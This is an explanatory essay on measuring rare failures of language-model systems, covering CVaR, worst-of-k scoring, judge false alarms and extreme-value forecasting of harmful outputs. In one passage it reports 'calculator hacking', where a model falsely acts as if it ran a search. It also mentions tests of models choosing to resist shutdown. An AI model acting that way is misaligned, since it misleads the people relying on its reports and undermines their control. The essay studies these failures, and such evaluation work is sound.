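Running each question once estimates the average failure rate efficiently, but it exaggerates how bad the worst questions are. If every question fails 5% of the time, about 15 out of 300 will happen to fail, and those 15 will look as if they always fail. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, analysed the same problem for banks, which simulate many future scenarios and estimate the loss in each from a limited number of trials. Noise in these estimates spreads out the losses and usually makes large ones look too common. They found that, to estimate the chance of a large loss with the least error, a bank with a large budget should increase the number of trials per scenario with the cube root of the budget and the number of scenarios with its two-thirds power. With eight times the budget, it should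 use twice as many trials in each of four times as many scenarios.

This applies to an evaluator who cares about each question's average loss. If the evaluator instead wants to know the share of all outputs that are bad, one run per question gives an unbiased estimate.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show that estimating the average failure rate can take far fewer repeats than finding the requests that occasionally fail. They sent 5,694 safety-test requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, first five times each and then 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, so five runs per request were enough to estimate the average. But the number of requests that produced at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Some of the additional requests may be false alarms, since the judge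 agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 responses.

To reduce the need to run every request 150 times, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the first five runs to predict which apparently safe requests were most likely to fail later. The 10% it ranked riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures. An evaluator could run every request a few times to estimate the average, then use the rest of the budget on the requests that look riskiest. The average should exclude these extra runs because they would make the system look worse than it is.

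## Average quality and rare bad outputs

Risk measures can rank the same two prompts differently because they give different weights to rare disasters.

### Two prompts for a pharmacy

Suppose an online pharmacy is choosing between two system prompts for its assistant. Prompt A tells the model to answer every question directly, while prompt B tells it to refer doubtful questions about doses to a pharmacist. Each output has a loss from 0 to 1. With prompt A, 98% of outputs have a loss of 0.05, and the other 2% recommend a dangerous dose and have a loss of 0.9. With prompt B, ordinary outputs are less convenient and have a loss of 0.10, but only 0.1% of outputs recommend a dangerous dose.

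| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.067 | 0.101 | A |
| 95% VaR | 0.05 | 0.10 | A |
| 99% VaR | 0.90 | 0.10 | B |
| 95% CVaR | 0.39 | 0.12 | B |
| Expected worst loss in 10 runs | 0.21 | 0.11 | B |
| Frequency × severity of dangerous doses | 0.018 | 0.0009 | B |
| Gini coefficient of losses | 0.25 | 0.01 | B |

### Value at risk

The value at risk at level β is the smallest loss that at least a share β of outputs do not exceed:

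VaR_β = min{x : P(loss ≤ x) ≥ β}

The 95% VaR is the largest loss the pharmacy can expect from an output outside the worst 5%. A's dangerous doses make up only 2% of its outputs, so they don't affect its 95% VaR, but they completely determine its 99% VaR. Limiting VaR is the same as limiting how often the loss may exceed some threshold, as Zollo and colleagues do for toxicity in their chatbot example.

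Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that losses beyond the VaR can grow without changing it. They consider this a weakness if the extreme losses are real, but an advantage if the estimates of those losses are poor, because VaR is then the more stable measure.

VaR can also mislead a deployer who combines systems. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, note that the VaR of two investment portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. The same could happen if the pharmacy used one assistant to check doses and another to check for drug interactions. Suppose each assistant fails independently on 4% of orders, and each failure adds a loss of 1. Each assistant has a 95% VaR of 0, but at least one of them fails on 7.8% of orders, so the 95%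 VaR of their total loss is 1. The conditional value at risk of the total can't exceed the sum of the separate values. Here it is 0.8 for each assistant and 1.03 for the total.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk is the average loss among the worst outputs. The worst 5% of A's outputs consist of the 2% with dangerous doses and another 3% with ordinary answers, so its 95% CVaR is (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.05) / 0.05, or 0.39. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that CVaR can also be written as:

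CVaR_β = min over c of { c + E[max(loss − c, 0)] / (1 − β) }

The VaR is always one of the values of c that minimize the formula. For B, c is 0.10 and the formula gives 0.10 + 0.001 × 0.80 / 0.05, or about 0.12.

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that losses vary continuously, but test scores often take only a few values, so many outputs can tie at the VaR. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR may then differ from the average of the losses above the VaR. In the pharmacy example, that average would be 0.9 for both prompts, even though A recommends dangerous doses 20 times as often. Including all the losses equal to the VaR would bring in every output and give the ordinary means. To calculate CVaR, the evaluator has to average exactly the worst 5% of outputs, counting only enough of the tied outputs to make up that 5%.

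The choice of 5% is arbitrary, but it makes little difference here. B has the lower CVaR for any tail between the worst 0.1% and about 32% of outputs. For tails of 0.1% or less, both prompts score 0.9, because those tails contain only dangerous doses.

*RCSP* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, uses CVaR because it is a compromise between the mean, which can hide rare dangers, and the single worst result, which one faulty measurement can determine. CVaR is still much more sensitive to faulty scores than the mean is. If a judge wrongly gave a loss of 0.9 to one in 200 of B's ordinary answers, B's mean would rise only from 0.101 to 0.105, but its 95% CVaR would rise from 0.12 to 0.20.

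### The worst of several runs

Another way to examine bad outputs is to run the same query k times and keep the highest loss. If each run independently has a probability p of a severe loss s, and otherwise has a loss a, the expected worst loss is:

a + (s − a) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

This measure is the expected loss of the worst answer in k attempts. If the risk is the same for every query, A still has a slightly lower expected worst loss than B over three runs (0.100 against 0.102), but B's is lower from four runs onwards.

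As with pass^k, the result depends on how failures are spread over queries. If A always gave a dangerous dose on 2% of queries and never on the others, its average worst loss would stay at 0.067 however many runs the evaluator tried. The mean, VaR and CVaR over all outputs would be the same as before. A worst-of-k test therefore helps reveal occasional failures but adds nothing for queries that fail every time.

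With n runs of a query and the losses sorted from lowest (x_1) to highest (x_n), an unbiased estimate is:

Σ from i = k to n of [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] × x_i

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k runs in which x_i is the worst. If nine of ten runs have a loss of 0.05 and one has a loss of 0.9, half of the possible sets of five contain the bad run, so the estimate for k = 5 is 0.475. When outputs are only right or wrong, the same calculation on scores instead of losses gives pass^k.

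OpenAI used a worst-of-k test in HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, worst-case performance was a third lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* gives average scores of 0.60 for o3, then OpenAI's best model on the test, and 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A one-third drop would put o3 at 0.40, still above GPT-4o's average. The main comparisons in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor, average eight responses per example, so they don't show the worst of the eight.

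Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, with six models and ten responses to each of 60 medical cases at a temperature of 1. DeepSeek-R1's lowest score was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 across one to three responses and about 0.4 across ten. As the number of responses rose to ten, the lowest scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B fell by two-thirds, and that of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, fell by about one-third.

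These drops probably overstate how much the medical advice varied, because noise in the judge's scoring also lowers the worst of ten scores. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, was also one of the tested models, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes MedGPT. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score at k = 10, below 0.1, but it also scored poorly on average, so its result is weak evidence about consistency.

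### Severity and inequality

Multiplying the frequency of a failure by its severity gives its contribution to the mean loss. With several kinds of failure, the evaluator adds up the products:

Expected harm = Σ_j f_j × s_j

Here f_j is the share of outputs with failure j, and s_j is the harm that failure does. Dangerous doses contribute 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.018, to A's mean and 0.0009 to B's. This comparison covers only the harm the pharmacy worries about most and leaves out the ordinary answers, where A is better.

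Wang and colleagues assign severity to questions instead of outputs. Doctors gave each type of question a weight w from 1 to 5 according to its clinical risk, and the overall score is Σwx / Σw, where x is the score on a question. The six models scored 13.3% lower on high-risk questions than on the others, so equal weights would have raised their overall scores. Even with these weights, a question about a fatal drug interaction can count at most five times as much as one about a routine consultation, which is a modest difference.

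The Gini coefficient measures how unequally losses are distributed. For n losses with mean m, it is:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2 n² m)

The Gini coefficient of the losses is 0 if all losses are equal and close to 1 if a tiny share of outputs accounts for nearly all the loss. When there are only two levels of loss, as here, it equals the worse outputs' share of the total loss minus their share of all outputs. With prompt A, the worst 2% of outputs account for 27% of the total loss, so the coefficient is 0.25. With prompt B, the worst 0.1% account for 0.9%, so it is 0.008.

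A low Gini coefficient doesn't make a prompt good. A prompt that recommended a dangerous dose to everyone would have a coefficient of 0, the lowest possible value. An improvement can also raise the coefficient. If A's ordinary loss fell from 0.05 to 0.01 and nothing else changed, nobody would be worse off, but the coefficient would rise from 0.25 to 0.63.

### Is the average enough?

One objection to tail measures is that they compensate for badly chosen scores. In the example, a dangerous dose counts as only 18 times as bad as A's ordinary answer. If its true loss is 50 on the same scale, the mean loss is 1.05 for A and 0.15 for B, so the pharmacy can tell that B is better from the mean alone, without CVaR.

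The second part of the objection is that choosing B would do more harm in total if 0.9 were the right figure. Over a million outputs, A's losses would add up to 67,000 and B's to 100,800. B has the better CVaR only because CVaR leaves out the best 95% of outputs, where A does better. The mean of the true harms is the right measure for a deployer who has many users and cares only about total harm.

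Evaluators can rarely measure the true harms. Most scores have an upper limit, so a judge that rates outputs from 0 to 1 cannot record a loss of 50. Dividing every loss by 50 would fit it on the scale, but the ordinary losses would become 0.001 and 0.002, a difference that few judges could detect.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three judges to score 11 models' responses to 901 socially sensitive prompts. On a harm score H from 0 to 1, ten of the models had a 95% CVaR above 0.96, which left little room to tell them apart. The paper therefore used −log(1 − H), which turns 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. This spreads out the high scores, but the paper describes both H and the transformed score as meaningful only for ranking.

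If only the order of the scores is meaningful, averages are hard to justify, including CVaR, which is an average over the tail. Stretching the top of the scale can change which prompt has the lower mean or CVaR, but not which has the lower VaR. CVaR partly corrects for a compressed scale because it gives 20 times as much weight as the mean does to each output in the worst 5%. But the correction is crude, because a fatal dose and one that causes a stomach ache count equally toward CVaR if both score 0.9.

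The severity of a failure is also hard to judge. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions in cases based on real requests for specialist advice. They call judgments of severe harm "inherently noisy" and counted an action as severe only if all three of its raters agreed.

Uncertainty about severity is a weaker reason to abandon the mean. The pharmacy doesn't need an exact figure, because B has the lower mean loss whenever a dangerous dose has a loss above about 2.7. Even if the pharmacy gave a 90% chance to a loss of 0.9 and a 10% chance to a loss of 50, the expected severity would be 5.8, and B would still have the lower mean loss. A severity estimate matters most when the plausible values are close to the break-even point. A deployer who can't agree on any figure can limit the frequency of severe failures, or at least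 report them separately, as the Princeton study did with safety violations.

The mean also doesn't show who bears the loss, and scoring individual outputs better doesn't fix this. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) notes that a response that some people strongly like and others strongly dislike can have the same average as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. Suppose 1,000 customers each ask the pharmacy's assistant 50 questions under prompt A, which produces 1,000 dangerous answers. Each customer might get one dangerous answer, or 20 customers might get only dangerous answers, perhaps because the assistant misreads their language.

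CVaR over outputs is also the same in both cases, because the 50,000 losses are the same. To tell the cases apart, the pharmacy has to average each customer's losses first. The Gini coefficient of those averages is 0 if the dangerous answers are spread equally across customers and 0.25 if 20 customers get them all. The CVaR of the averages is 0.067 in the first case and 0.39 in the second.

Comparing groups of users is more practical when the evaluator has few outputs per person, but the worst group's score can also hide changes. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested prompts for detecting toxic comments in six languages. One prompt raised accuracy by 6.1 percentage points in Amharic, which had the lowest accuracy under the original prompt. German then had the lowest accuracy, so the worst-language score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically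 significant.

### When the average and the tail agree

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the mean, VaR and CVaR are all weighted averages of the losses sorted from best to worst. The mean gives every position equal weight, VaR puts all the weight on one position, and CVaR spreads it evenly over the worst ones. If one prompt is at least as good as another at every position, none of these measures can rank it lower. The measures can disagree about which prompt is better only if each prompt is better at some positions. In the pharmacy example, A is better for the first 98% of positions, B is better from there to 99.9%, and the two are equal after that.

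A change that removes severe failures without affecting ordinary answers therefore improves both the average and the tail. If the pharmacy halved A's rate of dangerous doses to 1%, the mean would fall from 0.067 to 0.059 and the 95% CVaR from 0.39 to 0.22. The tail improves much more, so an evaluator who looked only at the mean might dismiss a valuable fix as minor.

The two goals conflict when preventing rare bad outputs makes ordinary answers worse, as B's referrals do. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that too much caution can reduce helpfulness or variety, and suggest paying less attention to the worst outputs in casual conversation than in medical advice. Improving ordinary answers can also make the worst ones more harmful. For example, an instruction to answer confidently even when unsure could save most customers a follow-up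 question but badly mislead the few whose questions the model gets wrong.

Caution doesn't always make severe failures rarer, because failing to help can itself be a severe failure. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems they tested. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering an important test. Strict scoring may partly explain this share, since the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the response only implied it.

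The pharmacy would reach the wrong conclusion about B if its loss covered only dangerous advice. Suppose 3% of B's outputs are referrals that dangerously delay treatment, and each of these should also have a loss of 0.9. B's 95% CVaR would then be about 0.60, and A would be better on both the mean and CVaR. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that their results have a similar limit, because a model can score well on harm by refusing or deflecting instead of completing the task safely.

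The same instruction can have opposite effects on different systems. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations, general-purpose models improved on a severity-weighted score, but specialised clinical tools got worse. The researchers think the tools' own system prompts already steered them towards suitable medical advice.

### Comparing the two in experiments

Abhishek and colleagues report the mean and the 95% CVaR for each of their 11 models. The table shows results for five of the models on the logarithmic harm score, where lower is better.

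| Model | Mean | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.74 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

Average quality and CVaR rank the 11 models almost identically. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, and their CVaRs are only 8% apart. The researchers conclude that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their tails, but these model-level results don't show this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came first on both measures, was also one of the three judges, although the judges didn't know which model had written each response.

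This is evidence that better models tend to have better averages and better tails. It is weaker evidence about candidate prompts for a single model, whose averages may be too close to give much indication of which prompt has the worse tail. The study also scored only one response per prompt, so its tail consists of difficult prompts and can't show how often a normally safe prompt produces a bad response.

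Changes to a system can improve safety and usefulness together. Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a more structured system prompt on 60 medical cases, and its average scores for both safety and effectiveness rose significantly. They didn't report whether its worst responses improved. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a training method that penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones. GPT-5, trained this way, was more helpful than o3 and its remaining failures were less severe, though the two models differ in other ways.

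*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It subtracts the old system's loss from the new one's on each input and takes the CVaR of the differences, which is the average of the worst 5%. If the CVaR is negative, the new system is better on average even on the inputs where it compares worst with the old one. The overall average must then improve too, because the average of the worst differences can't be lower than the average of all of them. The paper also proves that a negative result guarantees a lower CVaR for the losses themselves.

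Neither of the pharmacy's prompts would pass this test as a replacement for the other. Switching from A to B makes most answers worse by 0.05, and switching from B to A makes a few worse by 0.8. The test is useful for finding changes without trade-offs, but it can't settle a choice that involves one.

The paper applied the method to short programs that language models wrote for tasks such as placing jobs on servers. In three case studies, choosing programs by the CVaR of the differences instead of the 95th percentile (the VaR) gave 46% to 62% more improvement over the existing programs on the worst 5% of inputs. The programs chosen by CVaR also beat the existing ones on average. These programs are much easier to score than a chatbot's answers, so the size of the gain may not carry over to prompts.

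Developers can also train a model on CVaR directly. Liu and colleagues trained one that lets users choose how much of the tail it guards against.

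## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

CVaR and the other tail measures are useful only if the test contains some of the bad outputs. The pharmacy's prompt B leads the model to recommend a dangerous dose in 0.1% of outputs, but about 37% of 1,000-output tests would include no such output. In those tests, B's 95% CVaR would be 0.10, the loss of an ordinary answer. The evaluator then has to estimate the rate of a failure that did not occur in the test.

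### What a clean test rules out

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.3%, because a system that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000.

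| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the Clopper–Pearson method covers any number of failures.

A failure rate far below the bound can still matter. If a system fails once in 100,000 conversations, 99% of tests with 1,000 trials will show no failures. Over a million conversations, the system would be expected to fail ten times, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or 99.995%.

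The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. With a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number is one failure a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains this example, but both quantities are given there as about 1.

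Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes even more data than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million samples.

### Many runs of few queries

In the 3/n rule, n is the number of independent trials, and outputs from the same query usually aren't independent. The organisation with 25 candidate prompts had 1,200 outputs for each candidate, but from only 200 queries. If all 1,200 were clean, the rule would seem to give a bound of 0.25%.

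Suppose one candidate always fails on 1% of queries, whatever the wording or run. A sample of 200 queries has a 13% chance of including none of the failing ones, while a sample of 1,200 different queries has almost no chance of doing so. If failures occurred independently at random in each run, the 1,200 outputs from the 200 queries would count as 1,200 separate tests. An evaluator who has seen no failures can't tell which situation applies, so the safe choice is to count queries, which gives a bound of 3/200, or 1.5%. This bound assumes that the 200 queries are separate draws from the population. A hundred requests written from one template may all miss the same failures.

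Kim and colleagues found that failures cluster around particular values. They tested three small models on school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On other problems, a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of the two other models' failures. The clustering would probably be weaker in single runs, because they counted a failure only when the majority answer over several runs was wrong, which removes most occasional errors.

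Finding queries that fail only occasionally still requires repeated runs, as Broadwater and Broadwater's test showed. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they ran each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

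Some of this increase could come from the judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000, 63% of perfectly safe requests would receive at least one flag in 10,000 runs. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's outputs.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

Suppose a system fails in 1 of every 10,000 outputs. A judge detects 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good outputs, which would be respectable on most tasks. The table shows the result for 100,000 outputs.

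| | Outputs | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | 9 |
| Good outputs | 99,990 | 500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 509 |

The share of flagged outputs is 0.51%, about 50 times the true failure rate, and fewer than 2% of the flags are real. The judge would flag about 500 outputs even from a flawless system. False flags remain a problem even with a much better judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that about half of the flags are false if the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags only 0.1% of good items.

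A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects for both kinds of error:

True rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.00509 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005), or about 0.0001, which is correct. The estimate is this accurate only because the example uses exact error rates and the expected number of flags. In a real test, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 22 from one sample of 100,000 to the next, which is more than twice the number of real failures the judge detects.

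The evaluator also has to estimate the judge's error rates from outputs that people have labelled. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 2,000 good outputs, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24% to 0.92%. The failure rate to be measured is 0.01%, so the uncertainty in the correction for false alarms is far larger than that rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test and the human labels. Its variance formula implies that when failures are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate, so most of the labels should go to good outputs. The evaluator still needs some failures to measure the detection rate, and may have to collect them deliberately. According to Lee and colleagues, the correction remains valid when the labelled set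 and the test have different shares of failures, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates in both.

That condition can fail when an evaluator compares candidate prompts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for two models can bias the comparison if the judge treats their outputs differently. The same could happen with two prompts. The pharmacy's prompt B often mentions the dangers of a wrong dose, and an unreliable judge might flag those warnings as dangerous advice.

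Human review of the flagged outputs removes the false alarms. In the example, reviewers would read 509 outputs and confirm nine failures, but they would miss the tenth, which is among the 99,491 outputs the judge passed. Even if they checked 1,000 of those at random and found no failures, up to 0.3% of the passed outputs, or about 300, could still be failures. The evaluator would therefore know that the system failed at least nine times, but couldn't rule out a much higher number without knowing how many failures the judge misses.

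Some judges miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions over several turns, estimates that its judge caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that a failure rate of zero from a judge can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. If a judge is known to catch a share s of failures, the bound after n clean trials becomes 3/(s × n). With s at 20%, 1,000 clean trials give a bound of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. However, s might be zero for a kind of failure that nobody described to the judge.

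People also overlook rare failures. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that reviewers missed a larger share of targets when targets were less common. In one of its studies, individual reviewers missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of items, and combining more reviewers' judgments didn't reduce the miss rate. Fewer than 2% of the pharmacy's 509 flagged outputs would be real failures, so its reviewers might miss an even larger share. Adding known failures to those outputs would make failures more common and show how many the reviewers catch.

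Even a check against live data may not reveal a grader's errors. Williams and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. But they used the same graders before and after release, so both figures would omit any failure that the graders always miss. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 but measured 35.2 after release. They attribute most of this 21-fold miss to differences between the test software and the live product, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

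### Forecasting from near misses

If a test runs each query once and none fails, all the queries look equally safe, but some may have come much closer to failing than others. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic use these near misses to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a specified bad behaviour on a single run. A query that fails once in 10,000 runs and one that fails once in a billion will almost certainly both pass a single run, but only the first is a serious concern.

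Estimating such small probabilities by repeated sampling would take a huge number of runs. In most of their experiments, the researchers instead wrote one harmful answer in advance and multiplied the probabilities of its tokens to get the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other harmful answer and requires access to the token probabilities.

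They then turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A higher probability gives a higher score. A probability of 1 in a million scores −2.63, 1 in 10,000 scores −2.22, and 50% scores 0.37.

The forecast relies on a regularity in the highest scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. For large enough ψ, the method assumes that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

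log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 queries reach the lowest of these ten scores and 1 in 1,000 reach the highest.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random draws tends towards one of three families. One is the Gumbel family, in which the share above x is 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the width. When x is large, this is close to exp(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues expect their scores to belong to the Gumbel family partly by analogy with how a model's training loss falls as computing power grows. That is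 an intuition, so the main evidence for the method is its results.

To extrapolate, let Q(n) be the score that only 1 query in n exceeds. By definition, S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n. Therefore:

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The published paper has log n − b in the last step, which doesn't follow from the lines before it and appears to be a sign error.

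Suppose the top 1-in-100 query in a test fails once in a million runs, and the top 1-in-1,000 query fails once in 10,000. For simplicity, we fit the line to only these two points, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

| Query | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.82 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
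| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the score, which here divides −log p by 1.5. With the sign as printed, the last forecast would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

The deployer may care more about whether any output fails. If n queries with elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n each get one run, the chance of at least one failure is:

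1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

The total risk for 100,000 queries on the fitted line is roughly 10%. This is several times the risk from the worst query alone, because many other queries have only slightly lower risks, and these add up. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to fail.

Small changes in the measurements can greatly affect the forecast. If the top 1-in-1,000 query had failed once in 100,000 runs instead of once in 10,000, the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 query would have dropped from 1.7% to 0.03%.

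### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests and on multiple-choice questions about an AI system's own conduct. For the first test, a model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. For the second, it wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The tested model then chose between two actions, such as accepting or resisting a shutdown. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries or system prompts.

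A log-normal method, included for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful requests: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
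| Harmful requests: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above a threshold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The fit to the ten highest scores was clearly better. For harmful requests, it also underestimated the highest elicitation probability in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the other method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. But when the researchers averaged the misaligned choices over ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

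The forecasts for harmful requests were still rough, with an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been wrong by factors of thousands. The small errors for misaligned choices are less impressive than they look, because many of the probabilities were already high and had little room to grow.

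In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers ran queries 100 to 500 times each on Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the outputs that contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that no later query would exceed the highest probability in the test gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on prewritten answers, although a keyword is a crude sign that an output would help someone do harm.

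The results give weaker support for using the forecasts to choose between similar candidates. Another experiment tested whether the forecasts could predict which of two models would write the more dangerous query for the same cost. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100.

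All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. A forecast can't account for attackers who adapt to the model or users who arrive with a new kind of request. The simulated deployments were also at most about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets, while forecasting for a billion queries from a test of 1,000 would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. And because the line is fitted to ten points, another sample of queries can give a very different forecast. Jones and colleagues don't give uncertainty estimates for their forecasts, but an evaluator could repeat the fit on several samples to see how much the forecast changes.

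Later work has built on the approach. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that extreme-value forecasts of their tail risk become more accurate. Instead of using prewritten answers, Angell and colleagues directly estimated how often any harmful answer appears, then used these estimates to predict the worst risk on unseen queries. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. Angell and colleagues split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests in the evaluation set, and the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set.

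### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling is another way to reach low rates. The evaluator deliberately tests more of the cases that are likely to fail, then gives each one less weight to compensate. If P(x) is how often case x occurs in real use and Q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, the estimated failure rate is:

Average of [P(x) / Q(x)] × (1 if x fails, 0 if it doesn't)

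Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the pharmacy's customers asks about combining two particular drugs, and the assistant fails on 1% of these requests and no others. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so a random test of 1,000 requests has only a 1% chance of finding a failure. If the evaluator instead makes half of the 1,000 requests about this combination, about five will fail. These requests are 500 times as common in the test as in real use, so the evaluator counts each failure as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is then 5 × (1/500) / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

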